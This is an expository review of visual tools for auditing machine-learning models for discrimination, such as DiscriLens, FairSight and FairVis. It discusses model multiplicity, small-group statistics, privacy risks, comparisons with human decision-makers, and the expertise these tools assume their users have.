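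Wang and colleagues chose RippleSet after trying other designs. One divided the space into irregular cells, but users found it hard to compare their sizes. Another used ordinary Euler shapes and was too cluttered. RippleSet removes the crossing outlines but can replace them with many small circles. As the number of subgroups grows, it may also become impossible to keep every subgroup's circles together in two dimensions. Wang and colleagues have not validated RippleSet's readability beyond seven intertwined sets. They also tested DiscriLens only as a whole, so we don't know how much RippleSet contributes.

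*RISE* (Chen and Grant, 2026) presents a newer tool that shows how a model's errors vary within each group. The tool subtracts each person's true outcome (0 or 1) from the model's predicted probability, sorts the results and draws a curve for each group. Suppose ten people in one group all have an error of 0.1, while nine people in another have no error and the tenth has an error of 1. Both groups have an average error of 0.1, but the first group's curve is flat and the second's jumps at the end.

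RISE also marks the points where the curves bend from small errors to large ones, and compares the positions of these points between groups. The curves show how errors vary, but they don't identify the attribute values of the people with the largest errors. An auditor would still need something like the attribute matrix to find the condition. Chen and Grant demonstrate RISE on example datasets and don't report testing it with users.

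### FairSight's input, mapping and output

FairSight's views instead show where in the process a difference between groups appears. Ahn and Lin divide the process into the input data, the mapping from data to ranking, and the output.

The input view plots people with similar attributes close together. If men and women form separate clusters, the chosen attributes probably reveal sex. The separation score is the largest distance from any person to the nearest member of the other group. In the loan example, it fell from 0.27 to 0.12 when Julia, the fictional analyst, removed marital status. A single unusual applicant could keep the score high even if the groups were otherwise well mixed.

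The mapping view is a grid with a cell for every pair of people. Each cell shows distortion, the difference between how far apart two people are in their attributes and how far apart they are in the ranking. Pairs from different groups have one colour and pairs from the same group another, and darker cells show greater distortion. Two applicants with nearly identical finances but very different ranks would produce a dark cell.

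FairSight summarises the grid in a group skew score:

group skew = total distortion between groups / total distortion within groups

Ahn and Lin read a score above 1 as a sign of structural bias. Their printed formula adds up distortions instead of averaging them, so the score depends on the sizes of the groups. With 125 men and 125 women, there are 15,625 mixed pairs and 15,500 same-sex pairs, and equal distortion everywhere gives a score close to 1. With 200 men and 50 women, there are 10,000 mixed pairs and 21,125 same-sex pairs, so equal distortion gives only 0.47, and real bias could go unnoticed. Dividing each total by its number of pairs would correct this.

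The output view shows people as a row of bars in rank order. A mark at the foot of each bar shows the person's group, and stripes identify people who did not truly qualify. Lines above the bars show how fairness and ranking quality change as the user selects more people. Julia uses these lines to decide how many loans to grant. Increasing the number from 45 to 50 raises the fairness score by 0.14 and leaves the quality score at 0.82.

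This view can mislead when one group is much larger. If 80% of the applicants are men, a fair ranking may have eight men in the top ten and look biased, as Ahn and Lin acknowledge. A line showing each group's share of all applicants would give the user a baseline.

### Detail and legibility

Views of individuals or pairs quickly become crowded as the number of people grows. FairSight's grid covers 31,125 pairs for 250 people and 499,500 for 1,000. RippleSet can combine individual marks when there are too many, but this removes some of the detail it was designed to show.

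Wang and colleagues admit that RippleSet and the attribute matrix can overwhelm users when there are many subgroups. They worry that users may stop at the scatter plot and blindly try to optimise the risk difference, which would again reduce discrimination to a single number.

In the student audit, the professor was most concerned about hard-working students, such as those who had few absences and were active in discussions. A gap affecting them mattered to him even if another subgroup had a larger one. An analyst needed the attribute matrix to find those students, because a point's position on the scatter plot does not identify them.

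A simpler interface would not necessarily solve this. Wang and colleagues argue that a simple chart can be hard to use if it does not support the analysis the user needs. A reasonable compromise would be to start with the scatter plot but print each subgroup's attribute values beside its point, so that users who stopped there would at least know which people each number describes. RippleSet could appear only when the selected subgroups overlap, since it adds little otherwise.

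### Small groups and privacy

Tools should hide some subgroup metrics, or show them only with a warning, because they are based on too few people. In one FairVis example, a subgroup that the model appears to serve badly contains just 44 women, recorded as both married and living as someone's child. Fewer than 20% of them, or at most eight, have the positive outcome. If the model's prediction for one of those eight changes, recall changes by at least 12.5 percentage points.

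Small subgroups produce the largest gaps by chance, and DiscriLens gives the largest gaps the strongest colours, which can make noise more conspicuous. A tool could use paler colours for uncertain results or draw confidence intervals on the strip plots. It should still label the affected groups, because users could otherwise overlook harm to a small minority shown in a pale colour.

The minimum size used in the hiring study excluded more than half of the positions from the analysis of Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, which left 772 of 1,746. They expect their figures to understate the total adverse impact, partly because of this exclusion and partly because 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four groups studied. A chart of these results should mark the untested positions as unknown.

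Correcting for the number of tests also reduced the share of tested positions that showed adverse impact, from 17.6% to 10.6% for Black applicants and from 6.1% to 0.8% for Hispanic applicants. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may still matter for enforcement, because an agency can choose to investigate individual employers. A tool could show both sets of results, with a different mark for positions that show adverse impact only before the correction.

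Privacy is another reason to limit detail. When a FairSight user points at one person, the tool shows that person's attribute values beside the average for the four most similar people. In the loan example, Julia learns that one woman is married and has no account. RippleSet shows each person's prediction, and a teacher who knows which girl in a class was often absent might recognise her in the display even without a name.

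A tool that hides small groups can still reveal decisions about individuals. Suppose it shows that a bank approved 7 of 12 women in a branch, and also 7 of the 11 women under 60. Anyone can subtract the second result from the first and learn that the bank refused the one woman aged 60 or over. Unrestricted filtering makes such subtractions easy, so a public version of the tool would need to check combinations of results as well as the size of each group. Views of individual people are safer when limited to auditors who already have permission to see the underlying records.

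## Comparing models for discrimination

Organisations usually train several models before picking one, and accuracy often doesn't settle the choice. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) showed that models with almost the same accuracy can give conflicting predictions for the same people. Wang and colleagues cite this finding as a reason to compare models in DiscriLens, since two equally accurate models may discriminate against different people.

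### How equally accurate models disagree

Marx and colleagues give a small example with 100 people in four groups of 25. Four models each misclassify everyone in a different group and classify everyone else correctly. All four are 75% accurate, but any two disagree about 50 people, and nobody gets the same prediction from all four. If one group consisted mostly of women, the choice of model would determine whether the errors fell on them.

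To measure such conflicts, Marx and colleagues start with the most accurate model of a given type, the baseline. They then consider every competing model of that type whose error rate is at most ε higher:

ambiguity = share of people for whom at least one competing model disagrees with the baseline

discrepancy = largest share of people about whom any single competing model disagrees with the baseline

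In the example, ambiguity is 100% and discrepancy is 50%. Discrepancy cannot exceed ε plus twice the baseline's error rate, because when two yes-or-no models disagree about a person, one of them must be wrong.

In the COMPAS data, with ε set to 1 percentage point, Marx and colleagues found a discrepancy of 17% and an ambiguity of 44%. Across eight datasets about reoffending and missed court dates, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. The share of people affected can also differ by race. In data on violent reoffending, the choice of model affected the predictions of 72.9% of African-American defendants and 37.2% of white defendants. Looking for the fairest model does not always narrow the choice to one. When Marx and colleagues looked for the competing COMPAS models with the smallest racial gap in accuracy, 102 models were within 1% of the best.

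Comparing only a few models can miss much of this disagreement. Marx and colleagues also trained 1,100 models by varying the settings of one standard method, and found an ambiguity of only 10%. But the variety of the models may matter more than their number. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports that a small set gives a reasonably good estimate if the models differ in both their training data and their parameters.

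*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found less disagreement among 78 models trained on records from Catalan prisons. The models had similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. Two models picked at random agreed about a person 91% of the time, but about 30% of people had a prediction that depended on which of the 78 models was used, not far below the 44% for COMPAS. Most of these people were close to the cut-off between the two predictions.

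Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces, which resolves disagreements between the models in the prisoner's favour. Compared with their ordinary scoring models, this reduced the false positive rate from 43.0% to 27.8% but raised the false negative rate from 17.0% to 31.1%, which poses some risk to public safety.

### Two models with the same average gap

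Two models can also score the same on a fairness metric and still treat people differently. Suppose a lender's applicants fall into four subgroups, each with 100 women and 100 men, and two models each approve 20 fewer women than men overall. Model A approves five fewer women than men in every subgroup, while Model B approves 20 fewer in one subgroup and equal numbers in the other three.

| | Model A | Model B |
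|---|---|---|
| Gaps in the four subgroups (points) | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20, 0, 0, 0 |
| Average gap | 5 | 5 |
| Subgroups flagged at a 3-point threshold | 4 | 1 |
| Subgroups flagged at a 10-point threshold | 0 | 1 |
| Subgroups flagged at a 25-point threshold | 0 | 0 |

Model B has fewer flagged subgroups than model A at a threshold of 3 points but more at 10, so an auditor who compares models by counting flags should try several thresholds.

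The better choice depends partly on what the lender can do about the gap. With model B, it could send the one affected subgroup's applications to a loan officer, who would review 200 of the 800. With model A, it would have to review all 800 or change the model. But if the lender does nothing, model B puts the whole burden on one subgroup of women.

Chance also affects the comparison. If about half of all applicants get loans, the standard error of the gap in one subgroup is about 7 points. A 20-point gap is then unlikely to be due to chance, but a 5-point gap could easily be. Model B may look worse only because its problem is easier to detect.

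### Six models of student performance

In their 2020 student case, Wang and colleagues trained six types of model: XGBoost (which combines many small decision trees), random forest (which averages many trees), a single decision tree, k-nearest neighbours, logistic regression and a support vector machine. They tuned each for accuracy. A machine-learning expert then compared the subgroups in which the risk difference exceeded 25 percentage points.

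The expert started with XGBoost, the most accurate model, and ruled out the decision tree and k-nearest neighbours because they had subgroups with larger gaps. He then compared XGBoost with the random forest, the second most accurate model. Four of XGBoost's five discriminatory subgroups also appeared in the random forest, with the same size and risk difference, and the random forest had others of its own. He concluded that XGBoost was the better choice for fairness as well as accuracy.

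The choice is fairly clear because the user hardly has to weigh one group of students against another. Switching to the random forest would leave four of the five problems in place, add new ones and reduce accuracy. Only the fifth subgroup might benefit, and this is uncertain because even a gap of 26 points under one model and 24 under the other would count as a difference. A user could check by lowering the threshold slightly.

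Matching gaps do not mean that the two models make the same predictions. In one shared subgroup, the models predicted different numbers of low scores although the risk difference was the same. This can happen if one model is equally harsher on boys and girls. (Wang and colleagues contradict themselves about which model predicted more low scores.)

When the expert compared XGBoost with logistic regression and the support vector machine, he found that they discriminated against mostly different subgroups. If one model underrates boys who are often absent and another underrates girls who rarely speak in class, choosing either model helps one group at the expense of the other. The sizes of the gaps don't show whose treatment matters more. A school could reasonably prioritize pupils for whom a low prediction has worse consequences, such as losing a place on a course. As with the choice of definitions,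 it should set those priorities before it sees the results.

### Before and after a correction

A user can also compare a model with a corrected version of itself. The same expert applied Reject Option to the random forest. This algorithm changes a model's predictions after training. In its usual form, it changes predictions close to the cut-off, giving the favourable outcome to the disadvantaged group and the unfavourable one to the other group.

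The expert first applied it to every subgroup with a gap above 25 points. Accuracy fell, and new discrimination appeared in the opposite direction. It was against girls, the protected group, because most of the original subgroups disadvantaged boys.

A correction can overshoot and create a gap in the opposite direction. Suppose a model predicts high scores for 14 of the 20 girls in a subgroup and 8 of the 20 boys, a gap of 30 percentage points against boys. Changing three predictions in each group would give both groups 11 high predictions. But if the algorithm changes seven in each group, 7 girls and 15 boys get high predictions, a gap of 40 points against girls.

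For the second correction, the expert chose the subgroups himself. He selected those with the strongest colours, which mark the largest gaps, and added some of the hard-working students the professor was concerned about. This correction reduced accuracy less and produced less reverse discrimination than the first.

That result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the user's judgement helped. Wang and colleagues describe it for one model and one dataset, without giving figures in the text. Correcting fewer subgroups also changes fewer predictions, so even a random selection might have caused less damage. A better test would compare the user's selection with a random one that changes the same number of predictions, and measure how much of the original discrimination remains in each version.

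### Lists and maps of many models

FairSight records every ranking the user produces. Its Ranking List View shows each ranking as a row, with columns for group fairness, individual fairness and utility (the quality of the ranking). Each score appears on a small linear scale, where a triangle marks the current value and a diamond marks the ideal.

Ahn and Lin calculate utility by adding up the truly qualified people among those selected, with more weight for higher ranks, and dividing by the highest total possible. Individual fairness depends on how far apart similar people end up:

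individual fairness = 1 − average difference in rank between each person and the four most similar people / number of people

With 250 applicants, an average difference of 50 places gives a score of 0.8.

Julia, the fictional credit analyst, uses the list to compare her five rankings. The last, from the fairness-aware algorithm, improves both fairness and utility, so she chooses it. Her choice would have been harder if fairness had risen and utility had fallen, because the list does not show how much utility is worth giving up for fairness.

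The linear scales can mislead when a score is a ratio. A group fairness ratio of 0.5 means that women's total is half of men's, and a ratio of 2 means the reverse. These imbalances are equally large, but on a linear scale 2 is twice as far as 0.5 from the ideal value of 1. A logarithmic scale would fix this. The list also doesn't show which applicants gained or lost a loan between rankings, so users could miss that two rankings with identical scores select different people.

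A list of dozens of models would be hard to use. *Visual Model Selection using Feature Importance Clusters in Fairness-Performance Similarity Optimized Space* (Kitharidis, Veenman and colleagues, 2025) instead plots each model by fairness and performance, then groups the models by how much they rely on each attribute. An auditor who regards marital status as a proxy could then avoid models that depend on it. However, the method learns to place models with similar fairness and performance close together, which could hide some differences in attribute use that an auditor needs to see.

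Commercial products may offer less support. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) reviewed tools that automate model building for human resources and found none that let users visually compare fairness trade-offs across models.

### RISE and InsightBoard

RISE, released in February 2026, compares models by the curves of their sorted prediction errors. Chen and Grant demonstrate it with three training methods, IGA, IRM and MBDG, on BDD100K, a large driving dataset. They use the data to simulate a change in conditions, such as from clear weather to rain. The last two columns below show how much the groups differ at the bends in their curves.

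| Method | Accuracy | Ratio of positive predictions between groups | Difference in position of the bends | Difference in error at the bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 98.3% | 0.858 | 0.395 | 1.449 |
| IRM | 48.9% | 0.972 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| MBDG | 96.0% | 0.828 | 0.042 | 0.040 |

IRM shows why fairness and accuracy need to appear together. It treats the groups almost identically but is wrong about half the time.

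The other two results don't match Chen and Grant's description. They call IGA balanced and say that MBDG has the highest accuracy but also has significant hidden disparities. In their figures, IGA is the most accurate and has by far the largest differences at the bends. Those differences may be partly an artefact, because the measure divides by the overall error at the bend, which can be tiny for an accurate model. Still, if the designers' reading of the curves conflicts with their own numbers, other users may well misread the curves too.

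*InsightBoard* (Chen and Grant, April 2026) compares models during training, so that developers can spot a problem before a model is finished. It adds fairness charts to TensorBoard, a widely used program for monitoring training. The case study uses YOLOX, a model that detects objects in images, on the same driving data.

The detector scored 85.2% overall, but 94.8% for men in daytime and 59.3% for women at night. This gap was visible by about the 20th pass through the training data. After the developers increased a penalty for unfairness and added targeted training examples, the overall score fell to 83.1% and the gap shrank from about 35 points to 18.

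The case doesn't show how much of the gap is due to sex, because the two groups also differ in lighting, and cameras generally capture less at night. Chen and Grant would need to report results for women in daytime and men at night to separate the two effects. The smaller gap of 18 points is also ambiguous, since it could come from scores of 90% and 72% or from scores of 77% and 59%. In the second case, the correction would have made detection worse for men without helping women.

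Neither tool has been shown to help people choose better models. Chen and Grant propose a controlled study of InsightBoard in which users would find the worst-served group, explain a trade-off and pick the best training run, but they leave it for future work.

### Comparison with human decisions

All these tools compare models with other models. A machine-learning expert who tried DiscriLens suggested comparing them with people too, since a discriminatory model might still be less biased than people are. This comparison may matter most to an organisation deciding whether to introduce a model at all.

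Comparing a model with human decision-makers would require a record of past human decisions, with the protected attribute and the resolving attributes for each case, and the model's predictions for the same cases. DiscriLens could already analyse both, because it can calculate risk differences from recorded outcomes as well as from predictions. A bank could compare its loan officers' decisions with a model's to see which subgroups each disadvantages. The student data would not allow this, since they record test scores and not teachers' decisions.

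Comparing errors is harder. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it cannot tell how many rejected applicants would have repaid. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that the decision-maker may have known things that the records omit. For example, a loan officer may have noticed differences in interviews between two applicants whose records are identical.

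The auditor also needs enough decisions from each person, because error rates are imprecise when a decision-maker has handled few cases (*Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, 2023). The same paper found large differences between individual doctors. If loan officers vary similarly, a model could be fairer than the average officer but less fair than the best ones.

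*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) notes that an auditor can change an applicant's attributes and see what an algorithm would have decided, but cannot meaningfully ask a person what they would have decided. Researchers can approximate this test by sending employers identical CVs under different names, though this tests new decisions rather than the ones on record.

Kaya and Bogers (2026) made such a comparison in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*. They analysed 58,765 searches for job candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. Software recommended 100 candidates for each job, and recruiters could use the list or ignore it and search for themselves. Kaya and Bogers measured fairness as the share of available women selected divided by the share of available men selected, so 1 means parity.

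| Who selected the candidates | Ratio of women's selection rate to men's |
|---|---|
| Software alone (top recommendations) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who ignored the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the list | 0.854 |

Here the human decisions were closer to parity than the software's, and the two combined were closest. The recruiters could not see candidates' names, photos or gender, so they may have been fairer than recruiters elsewhere. The software may have learned from an earlier period when recruiters could see names and photos.

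The comparison between the two groups of recruiters is uncertain because recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on how difficult a job seemed and its industry. The evidence that recruiters improved on the software is stronger because it comes from the same jobs. For jobs where they used the list, its top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710, while the candidates they contacted had a ratio of 0.854.

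The ratios also count every available CV, whether or not the person was qualified for the job. A search for engineers could therefore produce a low ratio because fewer women are engineers. Kaya and Bogers inferred many candidates' gender from their first names, but their results followed the same pattern when they used only self-reported gender. Jobindex doesn't know whom employers hired, so the study compares only who got a message from a recruiter.

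## What the tools assume their users know

DiscriLens relies on its users for judgements that the software cannot make. Wang and colleagues expect users to have some expertise in machine learning and call domain knowledge essential for analysing discrimination. An audit also draws on knowledge of discrimination law and the experience of the people the model is used to assess. Julia, the fictional credit analyst, would have needed all four to decide whether an applicant's account status justified a gap between women and men.

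| Expertise | What it could tell Julia about account status | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine learning** | Whether account status predicts repayment as well for women as for men, or only seems to by chance | A data scientist |
| **Domain** | Why lenders ask about accounts, and how this bank recorded them | A loan officer |
| **Discrimination law** | Whether the bank could defend the criterion if it disadvantages women | A lawyer |
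| **Experience of those affected** | Whether couples usually keep the household's account in the husband's name | Married women who have applied for loans |

FairVis demands less domain knowledge. Users can enter the groups they know are at risk. Cabrera and colleagues also had in mind cases where nobody has defined the groups in advance, so FairVis suggests some. These suggestions can make up for not knowing where to look, but users must still judge whether a difference is justified, and FairVis has no setting for recording that judgement. DiscriLens has such a setting, but no step for consulting a lawyer or the students whom the model scores.

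The case for letting users set the definition of discrimination depends on five premises:

1. No single definition of discrimination fits every domain.
2. People who know a domain can tell justified differences from unjustified ones.
3. The people who use the tool know the domain.
4. They can express what they know through the tool's controls.
5. When they disagree, they have a way to settle or report the disagreement.

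Wang and colleagues do not lay out the argument this way, but their design depends on every step. If any step is wrong, DiscriLens will still draw its charts, and readers will not be able to tell from the results that an attribute's label was a guess.

### Definitions for domains and definitions for users

Definitions of fairness almost certainly have to vary. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) reviews 95 studies and describes fairness as dependent on context, with no universal definition. According to *I think this is fair*, researchers have proposed 109 fairness metrics, of which more than 20 are in wide use. Thresholds vary too, with some auditors applying the four-fifths rule and others allowing a difference of up to 10 percentage points. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) notes that there is no unified standard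 for these thresholds.

This supports a separate definition for each domain, not for each user. A regulator, a professional body or the organisation itself could choose one and apply it to everybody, as the EEOC did for hiring. Lenders already use definitions of discrimination specific to their field, according to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people who build AI systems in companies. Where such a definition exists, a threshold slider mainly lets users depart from it. A tool could let an organisation lock the agreed settings for formal audits and leave them adjustable for exploration.

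### Knowing a domain and judging what is fair

The professor who tried DiscriLens was well placed to say which attributes affect how much students learn. But labelling absence as a resolving attribute also means judging that the school may rightly accept a gap between boys and girls if absence accounts for it, and teaching experience does not settle whether such a gap is acceptable.

*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) describes credit score and annual income as legitimate grounds for a loan decision because they are objective and relevant to the task. A loan officer can confirm that income is relevant. But if women in the area earn less because employers discriminate against them, the bank has to decide whether to let that disadvantage affect who gets a loan, and knowing how well income predicts repayment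 won't answer that.

People who know a domain may also share its prejudices. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, a participant who had been a teacher suspected that parents' education could bias a teacher's view of a pupil. An outsider might never have thought of this, but a teacher who had the bias without noticing it would probably treat the parents' education as harmless background information.

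Experts also differ from the public in what they value. Deng and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which AI practitioners were more likely than the public to put fairness ahead of performance, while the public gave more weight to privacy, transparency and accountability. Practitioners are therefore not necessarily less concerned about fairness, but an audit that consults only them will reflect their priorities. Some objections from the people affected may not concern outcomes. A student might resent a model that uses the parent named on a form, even if it causes no gap between groups, and calculating risk differences would not reveal that objection. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* says that procedural fairness is harder to assess than outcome fairness and has no standard metrics.

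Domain knowledge is therefore necessary for a good label but not sufficient.

### Who uses fairness tools in practice

The assumption that users know the domain has the most evidence against it. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267, and found a mismatch between what researchers offered and what product teams needed. Later researchers cite this work to argue that no single developer is likely to have all the cultural and domain knowledge that a fairness problem requires. In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021) found that teams struggled to compare a system's performance between groups of people because they had too little contact with domain experts and the people directly affected, and because business pressures led them to put customers ahead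 of marginalised groups.

*Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* observed eleven practitioners as they built a model to decide which pupils in Portuguese secondary schools needed extra tutoring, then tried Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 while thinking aloud. All had encountered fairness problems in their jobs, but none had used a toolkit. Nine assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute, and seven of them tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive attributes such as sex or address. None of the seven considered whether other attributes might act as proxies for them.

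The researchers deliberately picked unfamiliar data, so the experiment does not show how much the participants knew about their own fields. One worked in education, and others in finance, retail or the oil industry. Proxies can occur in any domain, so unfamiliarity with Portuguese schools doesn't explain why the participants overlooked them. A DiscriLens user who had never heard of proxies would have no reason to look for one.

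The participants recognised some of their limits. One wanted to ask experts on the Portuguese education system which attributes might cause bias, and another wanted to talk to education and legal experts before building any model. In an accompanying survey, 21 of 27 respondents said they would involve legal or regulatory experts in a fairness problem, and 20 said they would involve experts in the business domain. But only 5 of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for fairness.

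People who know both machine learning and the domain may still be new to fairness. *Experts' View on Challenges and Needs for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) surveyed 136 educational researchers and practitioners, who usually had experience developing AI systems but were relatively new to thinking about fairness. They are close to the user Wang and colleagues describe, but they would still need help with the labels.

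More recent studies find that awareness has improved more than knowledge. Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners across 23 countries. Some at first confused fairness with accuracy, and many worked on projects that put deadlines and missing features first. According to Deng and colleagues, studies since 2023 more often describe established procedures for fairness testing and regular use of toolkits. Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies report that people responsible for this work often lack the training for it. In interviews from 2021 to 2025, researchers kept finding practitioners who did not understand the difference between disparate impact, which compares approval rates for everyone, and equal opportunity, which compares them only for people who qualify.

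Companies often struggle to bring in domain experts. Deng and colleagues cite two studies, from 2024 and 2025, in which attempts to involve experts in evaluating models failed because schedules did not match and the budget was too small. Every healthcare study in their review found that privacy and compliance rules made it difficult for developers to share internal data with clinicians. An expert who cannot see the records can still suggest resolving attributes, but cannot use the small charts in DiscriLens to check how those attributes are distributed.

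Most of this evidence comes from practitioners describing their own work. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, while only two ran controlled experiments and nine included participants from Asia. Few concern visual tools. The studies are good evidence about who is likely to use such a tool in a company, but they don't measure how well those people would label attributes.

### Turning knowledge into settings

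Users who have the right knowledge may be unable to apply it in the tool. In the tutoring experiment, seven practitioners initially planned to predict a number, such as a grade. Five of them switched to predicting a category when they saw that the toolkits supported this better, and only two participants in the whole study objected to changing the question to suit the software.

DiscriLens is similarly restricted to yes-or-no outcomes. The student data are split at a score of 69, so scores of 30 and 68 count as the same outcome, while 68 and 70 count as different ones. A teacher, however, may care most about pupils who have fallen far behind. The professor could change which attributes justified a difference, but that would not have corrected a badly chosen cut-off.

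Domain experts also tend to state requirements in terms that a tool cannot use directly. Boufaied and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a loan system treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". A developer can't tell from this which metric to use. Read literally, it would forbid the bank from considering whether applicants can afford the loan. Somebody has to ask the expert which financial attributes are acceptable and why, then translate the answers into labels.

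That conversation often goes badly. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, data scientists had trouble explaining fairness results to managers and compliance staff, while people trained in law, ethics or design had trouble turning their principles into instructions for engineers. Dragging an attribute in DiscriLens is easier than writing code, but it also makes it easy to accept a suggestion without giving a reason, as the professor did when he left "relationship" on the list.

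### Disagreement and interested parties

The professor warned that two analysts who were both trying to be fair "might draw opposite conclusions." Comparing the results of several definitions helps such analysts, because it shows them which label they disagree about.

It helps less when a user wants a particular answer. In the admissions example, six of the 12 combinations of resolving attributes and threshold flagged no subgroup, and the other six flagged at least one. A university that wanted to clear its admissions process could report one of the first six, and a lawyer suing the university could report one of the rest.

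According to a review by Deng and colleagues, a 2023 study by Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues found that many practitioners calculated every metric in a fairness toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then used the ones they picked to argue that a model was fair. The review also describes companies that adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations. A tool with more settings gives such a company more results to choose from, so there needs to be some check on whoever customises it.

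### A decision tree for choosing a metric

A tool can guide users who do not know which fairness metric to choose. In *FairCompass*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) combined FairVis with the Fairness Compass, an existing decision tree that leads users to a metric through a series of questions. They designed the system without assuming that users know anything about fairness in machine learning. They did not test it with users, and their evidence is a walkthrough they wrote themselves.

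In the walkthrough, a practitioner examines a model of people's incomes, which a lender wants to use when deciding how much to lend. She answers three questions:

- **Is there a policy to follow, such as affirmative action?** She asks her colleagues and answers no.
- **Do the groups have equal base rates?** She sees that two-thirds of the people in the data are men, and answers that the rates are unequal but should be equal.
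- **Do any attributes explain differences in the outcome?** She names occupation and working hours.

The tree then recommends conditional statistical parity, a rule close to the one in DiscriLens, which requires equal rates of favourable outcomes among people alike in the explaining attributes. She finds that the model predicts high incomes for a smaller share of women than men in every occupation, with a gap of 34 percentage points among managers. The gap exceeds 15 points at each of the three most common lengths of working week. She concludes that the lender should not use the model.

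She confuses a group's base rate with its share of the data, although women could make up a third of the records and still have the same base rate as men. The base rates in this dataset do differ, so her answer was right even though her reason was wrong. She also checks occupation and working hours separately, although the metric requires people to be alike in both, so her conclusion may well be correct but she hasn't established it. In the admissions example, gaps within each major disappeared once the comparison also took scores into account.

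If the designers' own example contains these mistakes, novices will probably make them too. The tree also leaves the hardest decision to the user, who must say which attributes explain a difference, and this amounts to choosing the resolving labels. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the tree's answer as the correct one. With the COMPAS data, they found that a user could reasonably end at demographic parity, which they fear could perpetuate existing bias.

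### Negotiation between stakeholders

*FAIRPLAY* (Behzad, Singh and colleagues, 2025) turns D-BIAS into a game in which up to five players try to agree on a causal graph of the data. They start from an existing graph and take turns strengthening or weakening its edges. Before the game, each player names the attributes of the people they want to see hired, such as a high grade average. Each player has a fixed budget of priority, so the more attributes they name, the less priority each one gets. Charts show who would be hired under the current graph and how well each player is doing. The players vote after every round, and the game ends only when all of them accept the graph.

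Four groups of five played with invented records of 4,000 job candidates. The roles were hiring agency, employer, manager, co-worker and union representative. The groups reached agreement after 5, 2, 3 and 3 rounds, in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. Players gave an average of 3.7 out of 5 to the statement that the activities had led to a fairer system.

The first three groups were university students and employees playing roles whose preferences Behzad and colleagues had set in advance. Only the fourth group had work experience in their roles and chose their own preferences. None of them stood to gain or lose anything, so they probably compromised more easily than a real employer and union would. None of the roles was a job applicant. A union representative may speak for workers, but a rejected applicant might know things about the process that nobody inside the company does.

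The players also agreed without seeing how their decisions would affect the model's performance, which Behzad and colleagues hid to keep the display simple. Accuracy fell from 76% for the original model to between 63% and 69% for the models trained on the four edited datasets. A measure of how often similar people received different predictions fell from 22% to between 0.04% and 3.2%. A model that gave everybody the same prediction would score zero on this measure, so a fall this steep, together with the loss of accuracy, needs checking before anyone calls it an improvement in individual fairness.

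Finally, the groups ended with different graphs. Behzad and colleagues take this as evidence that such tools are needed. It also means the outcome depended on who took part, much as the result of a DiscriLens audit depends on the analyst. Negotiation among the right people can make a definition more legitimate, but the definition still depends on them.

### Prompts at the moment of choice

*Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) suggested that toolkits could warn users who were about to make a common mistake. In *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows*, Li and Toxtli-Hernández (2026) tested a simple warning of this kind. They gave people with at least some college education ten minutes to build the most accurate mortgage-approval model they could from 10,000 American loan records.

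Li and Toxtli-Hernández recruited 48 people and excluded 14 who failed attention checks or did not follow the instructions, which left 17 in each of two conditions. In one condition, participants saw only how well their model performed. In the other, they also saw a warning whenever they selected race, gender or ethnicity as an input, and afterwards a chart of the model's true positive rate for each group. They could ignore both the warning and the chart.

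| Average result | Performance only | With warning and chart |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive attributes used, out of 3 | 2.35 | 1.12 |
| Largest gap in true positive rates (points) | 14.2 | 4.7 |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 72.1 | 68.0 |
| Moral acceptability of own model, out of 7 | 3.60 | 3.05 |

The first two differences are statistically significant and the last two are not. The effect on the models is impressive for a change that is so easy to make, and the evidence for it comes from a comparison with a control group, unlike the evidence for FairCompass and FairPlay. The experiment can't show whether the warning or the chart was responsible, because the participants who got one also got the other.

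It also tested people who were building a model, not auditing one. The warning encouraged them to drop sensitive attributes, which the 2022 study had identified as a mistake when people rely on it alone. The gap shrank here, but it might not in data with strong proxies. When a user accepts a resolving attribute in a tool such as DiscriLens, a more useful prompt would ask why that attribute justifies a difference. This prompt would need its own test, because people can comply with a warning by clearing a box, but answering this question takes knowledge they may not have.

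### Teams and written reasons

If one user rarely has all the expertise, several people can share the work. In Wang and colleagues' own case study of DiscriLens, the professor supplied the domain knowledge and two machine-learning experts did most of the analysis. No lawyer or students took part. The study is therefore better evidence that DiscriLens works for a small team than that it works for its intended user, a single person with both kinds of expertise.

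In the loan example, a data scientist, a loan officer, a lawyer and some borrowers could each answer the question about account status they know best. Someone would still have to decide on the final label, but the bank would know who decided and on what information.

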